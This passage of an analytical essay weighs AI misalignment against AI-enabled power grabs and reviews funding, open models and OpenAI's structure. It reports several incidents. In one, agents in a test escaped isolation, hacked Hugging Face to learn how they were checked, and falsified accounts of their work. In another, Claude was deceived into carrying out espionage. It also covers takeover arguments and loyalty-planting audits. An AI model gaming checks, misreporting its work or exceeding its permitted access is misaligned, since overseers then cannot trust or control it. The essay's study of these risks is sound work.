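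He has a point, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the bill to ban uncontrollable AI are early examples of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Timing matters most, because resistance is strongest while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička himself expects the conflict over AI to cause some of the most serious disruption.

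### A longer list

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse dispute that an aligned AI would solve all of humanity's other problems. They argue that AI will speed up technology so much that people won't have time to deal with the consequences one by one. Each year, the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power companies use to run AI grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers can grow about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it does today, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

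*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates rapid technological progress by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years, while people think no faster than they do now. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

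Such a decade would bring new weapons and new ways for a few people to take over. It would also raise questions that hardly appear in the other plans. For example, if advanced industry makes resources in space valuable, the first country or company to reach them might keep most of them. AI could also improve or distort how societies work out what is true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that an aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems. But some will arrive before it does, and some solutions work only if adopted early. For example, rivals are much more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, build AI tools for better decisions, and begin work on laws for property in space.

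They also want early work on the rights of digital beings, a concern close to that of Bowman, whose plan is the only one in the table with specific goals for the welfare of AI systems. Leaving welfare out makes planning simpler, because a safeguard that protects people may harm an AI that has interests of its own. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets, which would help people keep their influence but might be unjust to AI systems that turned out to deserve rights. Nobody can weigh that benefit against the possible injustice properly without knowing more about whether such systems can be harmed.

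### Has anyone else taken the job?

The usual defence of these omissions is division of labour. Altman writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and he is surely right. Under that defence, each omission is acceptable only if somebody else has taken on the risk and has the means to deal with it.

Resilience to misuse and disruption has a wealthy sponsor in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, and planned to invest at least $1 billion within the year. It has also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, though without a time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. Its main announcements by October 2026 were:

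| Programme | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research on Alzheimer's disease | April | $100 million |
| Jobs and the economy | May | $250 million |
| AI resilience | June | More than $130 million, still being finalised |
| Public health data | September | More than $125 million |
| Community nonprofits | October | $50 million |

*Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) gives the figure for resilience, and *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) gives the one for jobs. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives the amount for health data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) gives the amount for community groups.

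Resilience received about a fifth of this money. That is much more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away for all purposes in 2024, but only about a thousandth of what the stake was worth in March.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, and that he now considers alignment only part of what is needed. He told Heath that even the safest models wouldn't solve the problem of job losses. The programme will start with engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

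The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the company will provide $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and support for cyber defence, at first mainly to water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks in the United States. Much of this is access to OpenAI's own products rather than cash.

Misuse therefore has a well-funded effort behind it. Job losses are harder to address, because $250 million can pay for research and trials but not for wages. American wages total trillions of dollars a year, so even $25 billion would replace only a tiny fraction of them for one year. Zaremba compares AI with fire, which societies learned to live with through hydrants, fire departments and building codes. A charity can pay for hydrants, but only a government can enforce building codes. RAND (2026) likewise calls on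 policymakers to make resilience the central goal of AI policy, and criticises the current wait-and-see approach.

Far fewer resources go toward addressing power concentration. None of Zaremba's four areas covers it, although he plans to add others and his funding for independent evaluators might help. Much of the published research comes from Forethought, the nonprofit that produced both *AI-enabled coups* and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. That paper also sets Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* agenda, which is about preparing for very rapid change. A research group can recommend measures, but it can't inspect a company's models or make an army use several suppliers.

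The OpenAI Foundation could do more here through its control of OpenAI than through grants. For instance, its board could bar any executive from changing a model's loyalties without approval from people who don't report to that executive. But the Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares, so any restraint that slowed the company would also reduce the money available for curing diseases and preventing pandemics.

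## Does misalignment have to come first?

Few people work on the risk of concentrated power. Some researchers would defend working on misalignment first, because a society can't safely use AI for any other goal until AI reliably does what people tell it to do.

### The case for putting misalignment first

Most remedies for the other risks rely on AI somewhere, so a failure of alignment could undo many of them at once. Training an AI to refuse to help with a coup is a safeguard only if the training works. The same is true of training an AI to screen customers' questions about viruses, or to run a government's payments to people who have lost their jobs.

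How urgent misalignment is depends on whether a misaligned AI would try to take over. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define AGI more strictly than most, as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They think the danger of a takeover is real, mainly because of instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal. Amodei finds this argument too neat.

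One objection to the claim that an AI would seize power is that huge power may be barely more useful than moderate power. Seizing it also has downsides, and an AI might find a more direct route to its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system far superior to people could seize power with little downside, and that it could take the direct route as well. Similarly, people know that they need water to stay alive, and they still look after their health in other ways.

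Another objection is that an AI may not have a single goal. Training may instead leave it with competing habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training selects habits because they work, and seeking power often works. They also expect any system worth calling AGI to be able to plan. They claim only that the argument is credible on present evidence, and say that establishing it would take extensive experiments.

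### What a would-be autocrat needs

A dictator would also want an obedient AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a plotter could do very little with a misaligned AI, because it wouldn't reliably carry out the plan. With an aligned one, the plotter wouldn't need the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The two researchers doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power. Even if developers succeed at alignment and avoid an AI takeover, the people who give the AI its orders may take over instead.

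Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a dilemma, but they think a developer could in principle reduce one risk without raising the other, so the size of the trade-off depends on the technique. They argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They have more hope for control methods, robust systems and, above all, good governance.

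Control looks like a good candidate because it limits and records what an AI does, no matter who gave the order. A log that would reveal an AI tampering with its successor would also reveal tampering ordered by the chief executive, but someone other than the chief executive has to read it.

The risk of a power grab also depends heavily on what the developer trains the AI to do. An AI that follows lawful orders but refuses to help with a power grab is much less useful to a plotter than one that follows any order. Claude's constitution is an attempt to produce the kind that refuses. Better training methods would help a company build either kind, and the company has to choose between them while it is training the model.

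That is why the choice can't wait until researchers have solved alignment. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson says he expects the danger of a coup to be temporary. Once AI systems throughout the army, the government and the economy uphold the balance of power, he thinks a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted it. By the same logic, if those systems are loyal to one person when they are deployed, that person's rule could be just as hard to end. So misalignment could be the more important risk without having to be solved first.

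### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI is 20%. If that doesn't happen, the chance that a few people use AI to seize power is 10%. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

| What changes | AI takeover | Power grab, if no AI takeover | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% | 72% |
| Someone halves the risk of AI takeover | 10% | 10% | 81% |
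| Someone halves the risk of a power grab | 20% | 5% | 76% |
| Better obedience halves the first risk and doubles the second | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Better training halves both | 10% | 5% | 85.5% |

In the second and third rows, halving the chance of AI takeover does five points better than halving the chance of a power grab. The gap exists because takeover is the larger risk. The order of the calculation makes no difference. If *p* is the chance of takeover and *q* the chance of a power grab, the advantage of halving *p* over halving *q* is (*p* − *q*)/2. If the two numbers were swapped, halving the chance of a power grab would do better by the same five points.

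The fourth row illustrates the autocrat's objection. Better obedience halves the risk of AI takeover, but the chance of avoiding both outcomes doesn't change. This result depends heavily on how much obedient AI helps plotters. If the second risk rises only from 10% to 15%, the chance of avoiding both goes up to 76.5%, so the work was worth doing. If the second risk triples to 30%, the chance falls to 63%.

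Published estimates of the risk of AI takeover differ enough to reverse the answer. Greenblatt's guesses range from 7% to 75%, depending on how much time the world is willing to make for safety work. Davidson gave an estimate of about 10% on AXRP. The next table keeps the risk of a power grab at 10% and changes only the risk of AI takeover. Results are rounded.

| Chance of AI takeover | Avoiding both | After halving AI takeover | After halving a power grab |
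|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Greenblatt, Plan A) | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| 10% (Davidson) | 81% | 86% | 86% |
| 20% (the example) | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| 75% (Greenblatt, Plan E) | 23% | 56% | 24% |

Someone who believes the bottom row should work on little besides misalignment. On Davidson's figures, misalignment and coups are equal, so it makes sense to work on the one with fewer people working on it, which is Davidson's argument for working on coups.

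The 10% for a power grab is also a guess. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over 30 years, compared with about 2% based only on existing political trends, ignoring AI. His figure covers one country, and he thinks China and Russia are at greater risk, whereas an AI takeover probably wouldn't be confined to one country. Multiplying the two numbers therefore gives a rough estimate at best.

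The calculation also treats both outcomes as equally bad. Someone who counts an AI takeover as a loss of 1 and a human dictatorship as a loss of 0.5 would start with an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24. After the change in obedience, it would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.19, so obedience would be worth having even though it more than doubles the risk of a power grab. On this view, a dictatorship is less bad than an AI takeover because a human is in charge, who might have some decent values or decent heirs.

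Of these estimates, the effect of obedience on power grabs has the least evidence behind it. People use numbers when they argue about the chance of AI takeover, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that the trade-off plausibly exists.

### Alignment work that backfires

Helping a plotter isn't the only way alignment work can do harm. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper advising governments and foundations that fund such work, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways it can do harm. They list them roughly in order of how much harm they expect, though they say the ranking isn't rigorous.

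The top concern is that alignment work could speed up AI development. Training on human ratings made GPT-4 more useful, and customers pay more for a more useful product, so OpenAI had more money to build the next model. If dangerous abilities then advance faster than safeguards, the alignment work has made things worse.

The next problem is false security. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it had grasped it. A company can similarly believe that a whole model behaves as intended when it only appears to. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky that Microsoft released a badly behaved Bing chatbot in 2023. Microsoft could probably have made it behave with existing methods, but then the public would have learned less about the problem, and those methods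 might not work on stronger systems.

They call the third way the dangerous valley. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model but lose everything it has, $100 billion, in a catastrophe. It will release the model once the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain $20 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so it wants the risk below 2%. If the risk is 15%, the company keeps the model to itself and nobody gets hurt. If alignment researchers then cut the risk to 5%, the company releases the model, and society faces a 5% risk that it didn't face before.

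The last item on their list is the "bad principal", their name for a person or group that has an AI aligned to it and wants to misuse it. Aligning an AI to its developer usually reduces misuse, because the developer doesn't want its customers to make weapons, but it doesn't help if the developer itself has bad intentions.

Guest and colleagues also describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in AI, with names and reasons. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it shows that an AI can do what a user asks and still be unsafe.

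To guard against bad principals, Guest and colleagues recommend licences for developing powerful AI, control over large computing clusters, and better protection for model weights. These measures would keep a powerful system away from criminals and hostile states but do little about an executive whose company already has the licence and the computers. Guest and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that restricting access to computing power might itself concentrate power.

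Even so, they conclude that alignment work is extremely valuable and that funders can manage all four problems. That seems right for the risks they mainly had in mind, accidents and misuse by outsiders. But "halving the first risk" is harder than it sounds, because in the first three problems alignment work can increase the danger from misalignment and ordinary misuse even without a plotter.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

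Richard Ngo, who did the research at OpenAI, proposes in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* dropping the distinction between misalignment and misuse, which the argument so far has relied on. As long as AI is a tool, a person does the harm with it. As AI becomes an agent, misusing it will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. From then on, he argues, the harm looks much the same as if the AI had decided on it alone, and only the first step differs.

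He thinks the technical work overlaps as well:

- Developers monitor users to catch misuse and monitor AI to catch misalignment, with much the same equipment.
- An AI that pretends to be aligned until the right moment is hard to detect for the same reasons as an AI with a hidden trigger that somebody planted.
- If one AI can send another a message that makes it misbehave, the problem resembles a jailbreak, in which a human user writes the message.

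For policy, Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more than whether it is human. The risk of terrorists getting a biological weapon is a reason to restrict open models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so the risk from states might be a reason to publish models that help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

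He suggests the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately because, he says, nobody usually needs to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge of it. He also expects people who fear small actors and people who fear large ones to split along party lines, and he wants a way of describing the problem that both groups can accept.

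If Ngo is right, the order matters much less, because the same work reduces both risks. In the example above, a monitoring system that cut each risk by only a quarter would raise the chance of avoiding both from 72% to about 79%, more than halving the risk of a power grab alone would. Davidson also sees many shared remedies. The two goals clash mainly over whether to have a single national AI project, but he thinks even that could reduce the risk of a coup if it were designed to, because so little restrains AI companies today. He would still prefer several regulated projects.

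But the first step matters more than Ngo allows. If an AI attacks a bank because of something it learned in training, the company has to fix the training. If it attacks the bank because a manager told it to, the training may be fine, and the police should investigate the manager. When a company monitors its own AI, the reports go to its leaders, so the monitoring will catch a rogue AI or a criminal customer but probably not the leaders themselves.

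### What three incidents support

Since 2025, AI systems have broken into real organisations in three well-documented cases, and each supports a different kind of risk.

The first is misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it later described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The attackers had persuaded it that it was working for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

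This case fits Ngo's account well, since the humans did little beyond choosing the targets and telling the lie. It also counts against the idea that obedience solves everything else, since Claude was useful to the spies because it followed their instructions. But it doesn't show that better alignment helps attackers overall, because a model that was better at recognising a false story would have been less useful to them. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's report of the case, which draws on the company's access to the attackers' conversations with Claude.

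The second case is closest to what Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

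Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment with it, had left the environment connected to the internet. So in both of Anthropic's cases, Claude was misinformed about its situation, once because spies lied to it and once because its own developer was wrong. More obedience would not have prevented either case. Three incidents can't show how Claude would behave when it knows that a target is real, and a low rate in tests is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere.

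The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence of the three for misalignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had told its agents to break into test programs by exploiting one specified flaw in each, and warned them that any other method would count as failure. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a channel for writing to one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

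Within hours the agents knew how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that OpenAI would read their records to check how they had got each answer. So hundreds of them tried to fool the checker, and some took part in experiments that could ruin their own score to learn something for the rest. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the checking worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than half of the agents on the board joined in anyway. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small, successful attempts to falsify what an agent had done.

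Nobody had ordered any of this, and the agents' instructions ruled it out. It also looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, since the agents gathered access to another company's systems just to pass a test. They gathered far more access than they needed, because submitting the answers they already had would have worked.

The case still can't show that AI systems want lasting power over people. The agents' goal was narrow, and many of them had impossible tasks. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off for the test. OpenAI may have trained the agents to cooperate with other agents, and some might have taken messages from the others as instructions. Many agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs,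 so nobody knows what they would have done next.

The investigation had limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

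None of these incidents involved a company's leaders using AI to seize power. That is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because the AI that would make a coup possible doesn't exist yet and a careful plotter would leave no incident to report. It still affects the debate, because attacks by spies and runaway agents have victims who report them. Evidence for misuse and misalignment will therefore build up faster than evidence for power concentration, however large each risk is.

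### What would change people's minds

The case for putting misalignment first would be stronger if researchers found the cause of the Hugging Face attack and couldn't remove it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the root cause. Estimates of takeover risk should rise if later models still hid their actions after such fixes, or did so without being given an impossible task, and should fall if the behaviour disappeared and didn't return, even in models that had no reason to think anyone was watching.

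In his Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson suggested several things to watch for signs of power concentration. They include the gap in ability between the leading company and its rivals, and whether companies share their strongest systems with several trusted institutions. He would also watch how much of the government and the army runs on AI, whether that AI has firm rules against breaking the law, and whether courts and legislatures can see how companies and the executive use the most dangerous abilities. If the gap widened and armies bought AI without such rules, his 10% estimate would look too low. Finding even one secret loyalty in a model in real use would be a stronger reason to raise it than any scenario.

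The black-box audits that mostly failed to find planted loyalties were one test of how well outsiders would catch a plotter. Davidson proposes a fuller test, in which a red team plants a loyalty and a blue team looks for it. Researchers would vary how much of the training process the red team controls and how much of the data and code the blue team can see. If the blue team consistently found the loyalty with the access that a real auditor gets, there would be less reason to fear obedient AI.

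Testing the trade-off itself requires a different experiment. A developer could train a model further to stop it scheming and measure, before and after, how often it deceives its overseers and how often it refuses illegitimate orders from people with real authority over it. If both became rarer, developers would have to treat obedience as a danger as well as a safeguard. If the model deceived less and refused more of these orders, they could pursue the two goals together, at least with that method and at that level of ability.

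## Does wide access keep power out of a few hands?

Training an AI to refuse illegitimate orders is one way to stop a few people from ruling through it. OpenAI relies more on giving the AI to everyone. Altman wrote in April 2026 that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI therefore wants as many people as possible to have general AI. Critics doubt that using a company's AI gives anyone power over the company.

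### What a customer gets

The argument for access is strongest where people lose today because the other side can afford more experts. A tenant can't afford lawyers as good as a big landlord's, but an AI as good as those lawyers would narrow the gap. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that wider access would decentralise power and bring more people's ideas into research. Altman and Pachocki also argued from history that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while shared power makes them freer and more adaptable.

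In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly agree that wide access would keep power out of a few hands. They write that if everyone had the abilities that help in seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But they don't expect everyone to have those abilities.

Customers only rent the AI. The company can raise the price, close an account or swap the model for one that refuses more requests, and it keeps the model, the data centres and the choice of what to build next. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity. A power company can also cut off a house, but it sends every house the same current and, unlike an AI company, has no stronger version to keep for itself.

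Unequal computing power would also give some people an advantage over others who had the same model. A customer might pay for one assistant while the company runs a million copies on a single problem. Davidson and his co-authors expect senior people at AI companies to have a lot of influence over who gets computing power, including for their own projects. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI is itself one of the industry's most powerful companies, with close ties to major investors. Altman answers that OpenAI must build data centres on this scale to make AI cheap enough for everybody. He may be right about the cost, but owning those data centres also makes OpenAI powerful.

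The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman describes power as lying either with a few companies or with the people who use AI, and leaves out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. Under this framing, OpenAI can present itself as a force for decentralisation even if it is the central provider. Altman and Pachocki partly filled this gap in June by calling for "open ecosystems" and a future in which many companies and countries can build AI.

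Competition matters because losing access to one company's models is less serious when customers can switch to others that are nearly as good. At present they can. In spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were all within about five points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests. If one company pulled far ahead, its customers would lose much more by being cut off.

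### Use, income, decisions and the ability to build

"Sharing AI" can mean at least four things. A company can let people use a model, give them part of the income from it, let them take part in decisions about it, or help them build their own. OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely shared, which covers the first three but not helping people build their own models.

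Sharing a model's profits, letting people use it and giving them a say in its training can easily happen separately. A country could receive a generous share of the profits from a model that its citizens aren't allowed to use, and a million people could use a model every day without any say in how the company trains it.

| Developer | Use | Income | Decisions | Ability to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
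| OpenAI | A personal AGI for everyone, but the strongest hacking abilities only for approved customers | A charity's stake in the company; a public wealth fund, if governments create one | Democratic processes that it hasn't specified; outside assessments | Some open models, weaker than its best |
| Anthropic | Claude for customers, with limits on dangerous abilities | A pledge by its founders to give away most of their shares | A trust that elects most of the board; outside evaluators | No open models |
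| Google DeepMind | Gemini for customers | No proposal in its 2025 safety paper | Outside auditors, under the White House accord | Some open models |

An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change it, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI published one called gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 to its customers two days later. Epoch AI scores the open model at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI therefore permanently shared a model that was well short of the one it was about to sell.

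Under Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders could give away most of their shares and still outvote all other shareholders combined on general matters. Each has promised 80% of their personal shares to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, which reports an estimate that their combined holdings could be worth up to $200 billion. That would make the pledge worth as much as $160 billion. But a special share will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that these votes don't depend on how much of the company they own and that new shares won't dilute them.

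Amodei has urged the leaders of the AI boom to give up power as well as money, but this arrangement addresses money much more than power. Anthropic does have a check on its founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Founders who firmly control the company could also resist investors who wanted to cut spending on safety. Still, Anthropic's customers don't choose the founders or the trustees.

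### Who gets the dangerous abilities

Preventing misuse makes it harder to share even the use of a model. If a model can find unknown flaws in most software, selling it to everyone helps criminals attack that software, while restricting it leaves a powerful tool with the company and the people it approves.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported at the time. Anthropic has also limited access to the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos models. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model built to find security flaws and develop fixes.

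OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers of Daybreak Red, the tier of its security programme for experts who test systems by attacking them with permission. OpenAI rates the model Critical and planned to offer it to all approved Red customers within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. They reported their findings so that developers could fix the flaws. By early December, OpenAI had brought GPT-6 Cyber to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, EconoTimes reported.

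The most exclusive stage seems to have been short, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers are unhappy with the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open model.

Some evidence supports their complaint. Programmers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the resulting attacks can still harm people who haven't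 updated their browser.

Restricting the strongest models therefore keeps some abilities, but not all, from criminals for a while. It also leaves OpenAI to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender. A bank can probably prove a good reason for access more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program can.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the strongest abilities with several independent groups, a middle course between general release and secrecy. Daybreak also shares access, with thousands of security professionals, but for a different purpose. OpenAI picks participants for their ability to protect software and doesn't require that they be able to check OpenAI. To do that, a group would need enough access to discover what the company's best model can do, and the freedom to tell others. A parliament's technical staff or a rival developer might qualify, but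 a customer who could lose its account probably wouldn't.

The coup researchers' proposal conflicts less with preventing misuse than a public release would, because checking a company requires giving far fewer people access. Ten well-chosen institutions might be enough. But each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal the model from. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten holders would be almost 10%. That risk may be worth accepting to prevent a coup, but a company that considers only misuse would not count that benefit.

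### How far behind everyone else is

A company's exclusive access matters less if the public soon gets whatever the leading companies have. One way to measure the delay is by how far open models, which anyone can use without permission, lag behind the leading companies' models.

| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
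| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, used a different index and got a similar answer for general ability. An open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model of the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so matching an older model is a long way from matching the best one.

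The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers train, deliberately or not, on public questions. If the post is right, Epoch AI's four months could be closer to eight. But the post gives a reason to doubt its figure. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may run the models badly.

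The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Many of the strongest in Epoch AI's data come from a few Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which could stop publishing new models at any time. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that customers can use. Much less is known about models that companies haven't released. In 2025 Davidson and his co-authors estimated that companies wait some months before releasing a model, and they expect this delay to grow as companies worry more about safety and security.

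In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Anyone can now benefit from the results, but OpenAI chose the problems, and outside mathematicians can't use the model on their own. Outsiders also can't tell how far ahead the model is in other subjects, or whether OpenAI is holding it back for safety, cost or commercial advantage.

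If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models trail the release by another four, anyone who relies on open models is seven months behind the company. Today that would probably be no more than a handicap. But OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up research about fivefold, and at that speed seven months would bring almost three years of progress at the old rate. Open developers might speed up too, but the leading company would have the automated researchers first. So the argument that wide access keeps power out of a few hands is weakest when AI is speeding up research, which is also when OpenAI most needs it to be true.

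### The cap on investors' returns

In 2023, OpenAI had a limit on how much its shareholders could earn. The limit was meant to share the benefits of AGI with society and to weaken the temptation to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process. The nonprofit in charge could cancel what the company owed shareholders if safety required it, and could pay for a huge experiment with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

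OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. All owners hold ordinary shares, with no limit on how much their value can rise. The change gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital and let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even after AGI.

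Whether the public gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on all its investors' returns had added up to $1 trillion, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
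| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. Below that, the public does better from the stake, and the Foundation can start spending it now. Above that, the public would have done better under the cap. The difference becomes enormous if AGI makes one company richer than any before it, which is the future in which people most fear concentrated wealth.

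The Foundation has a partial remedy, a right to significantly more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Based on the Foundation's $130 billion stake, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth about $5 trillion to meet that condition, or more if it sells new shares in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't say in its description how many shares the Foundation would get.

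The best defence of the change is that it paid for access. Altman wants huge data centres so that AI becomes cheap, and investors provide more money when their returns have no ceiling. On this view, OpenAI gave up one way of sharing AI to pay for another. But the company also meant the cap to make a dangerous release less tempting, and that safeguard is gone. The pressure may grow if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company announced it had confidentially filed the paperwork on 8 June 2026, though it hadn't decided on the timing. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) notes that Altman published his plan for broad benefit alongside that announcement.

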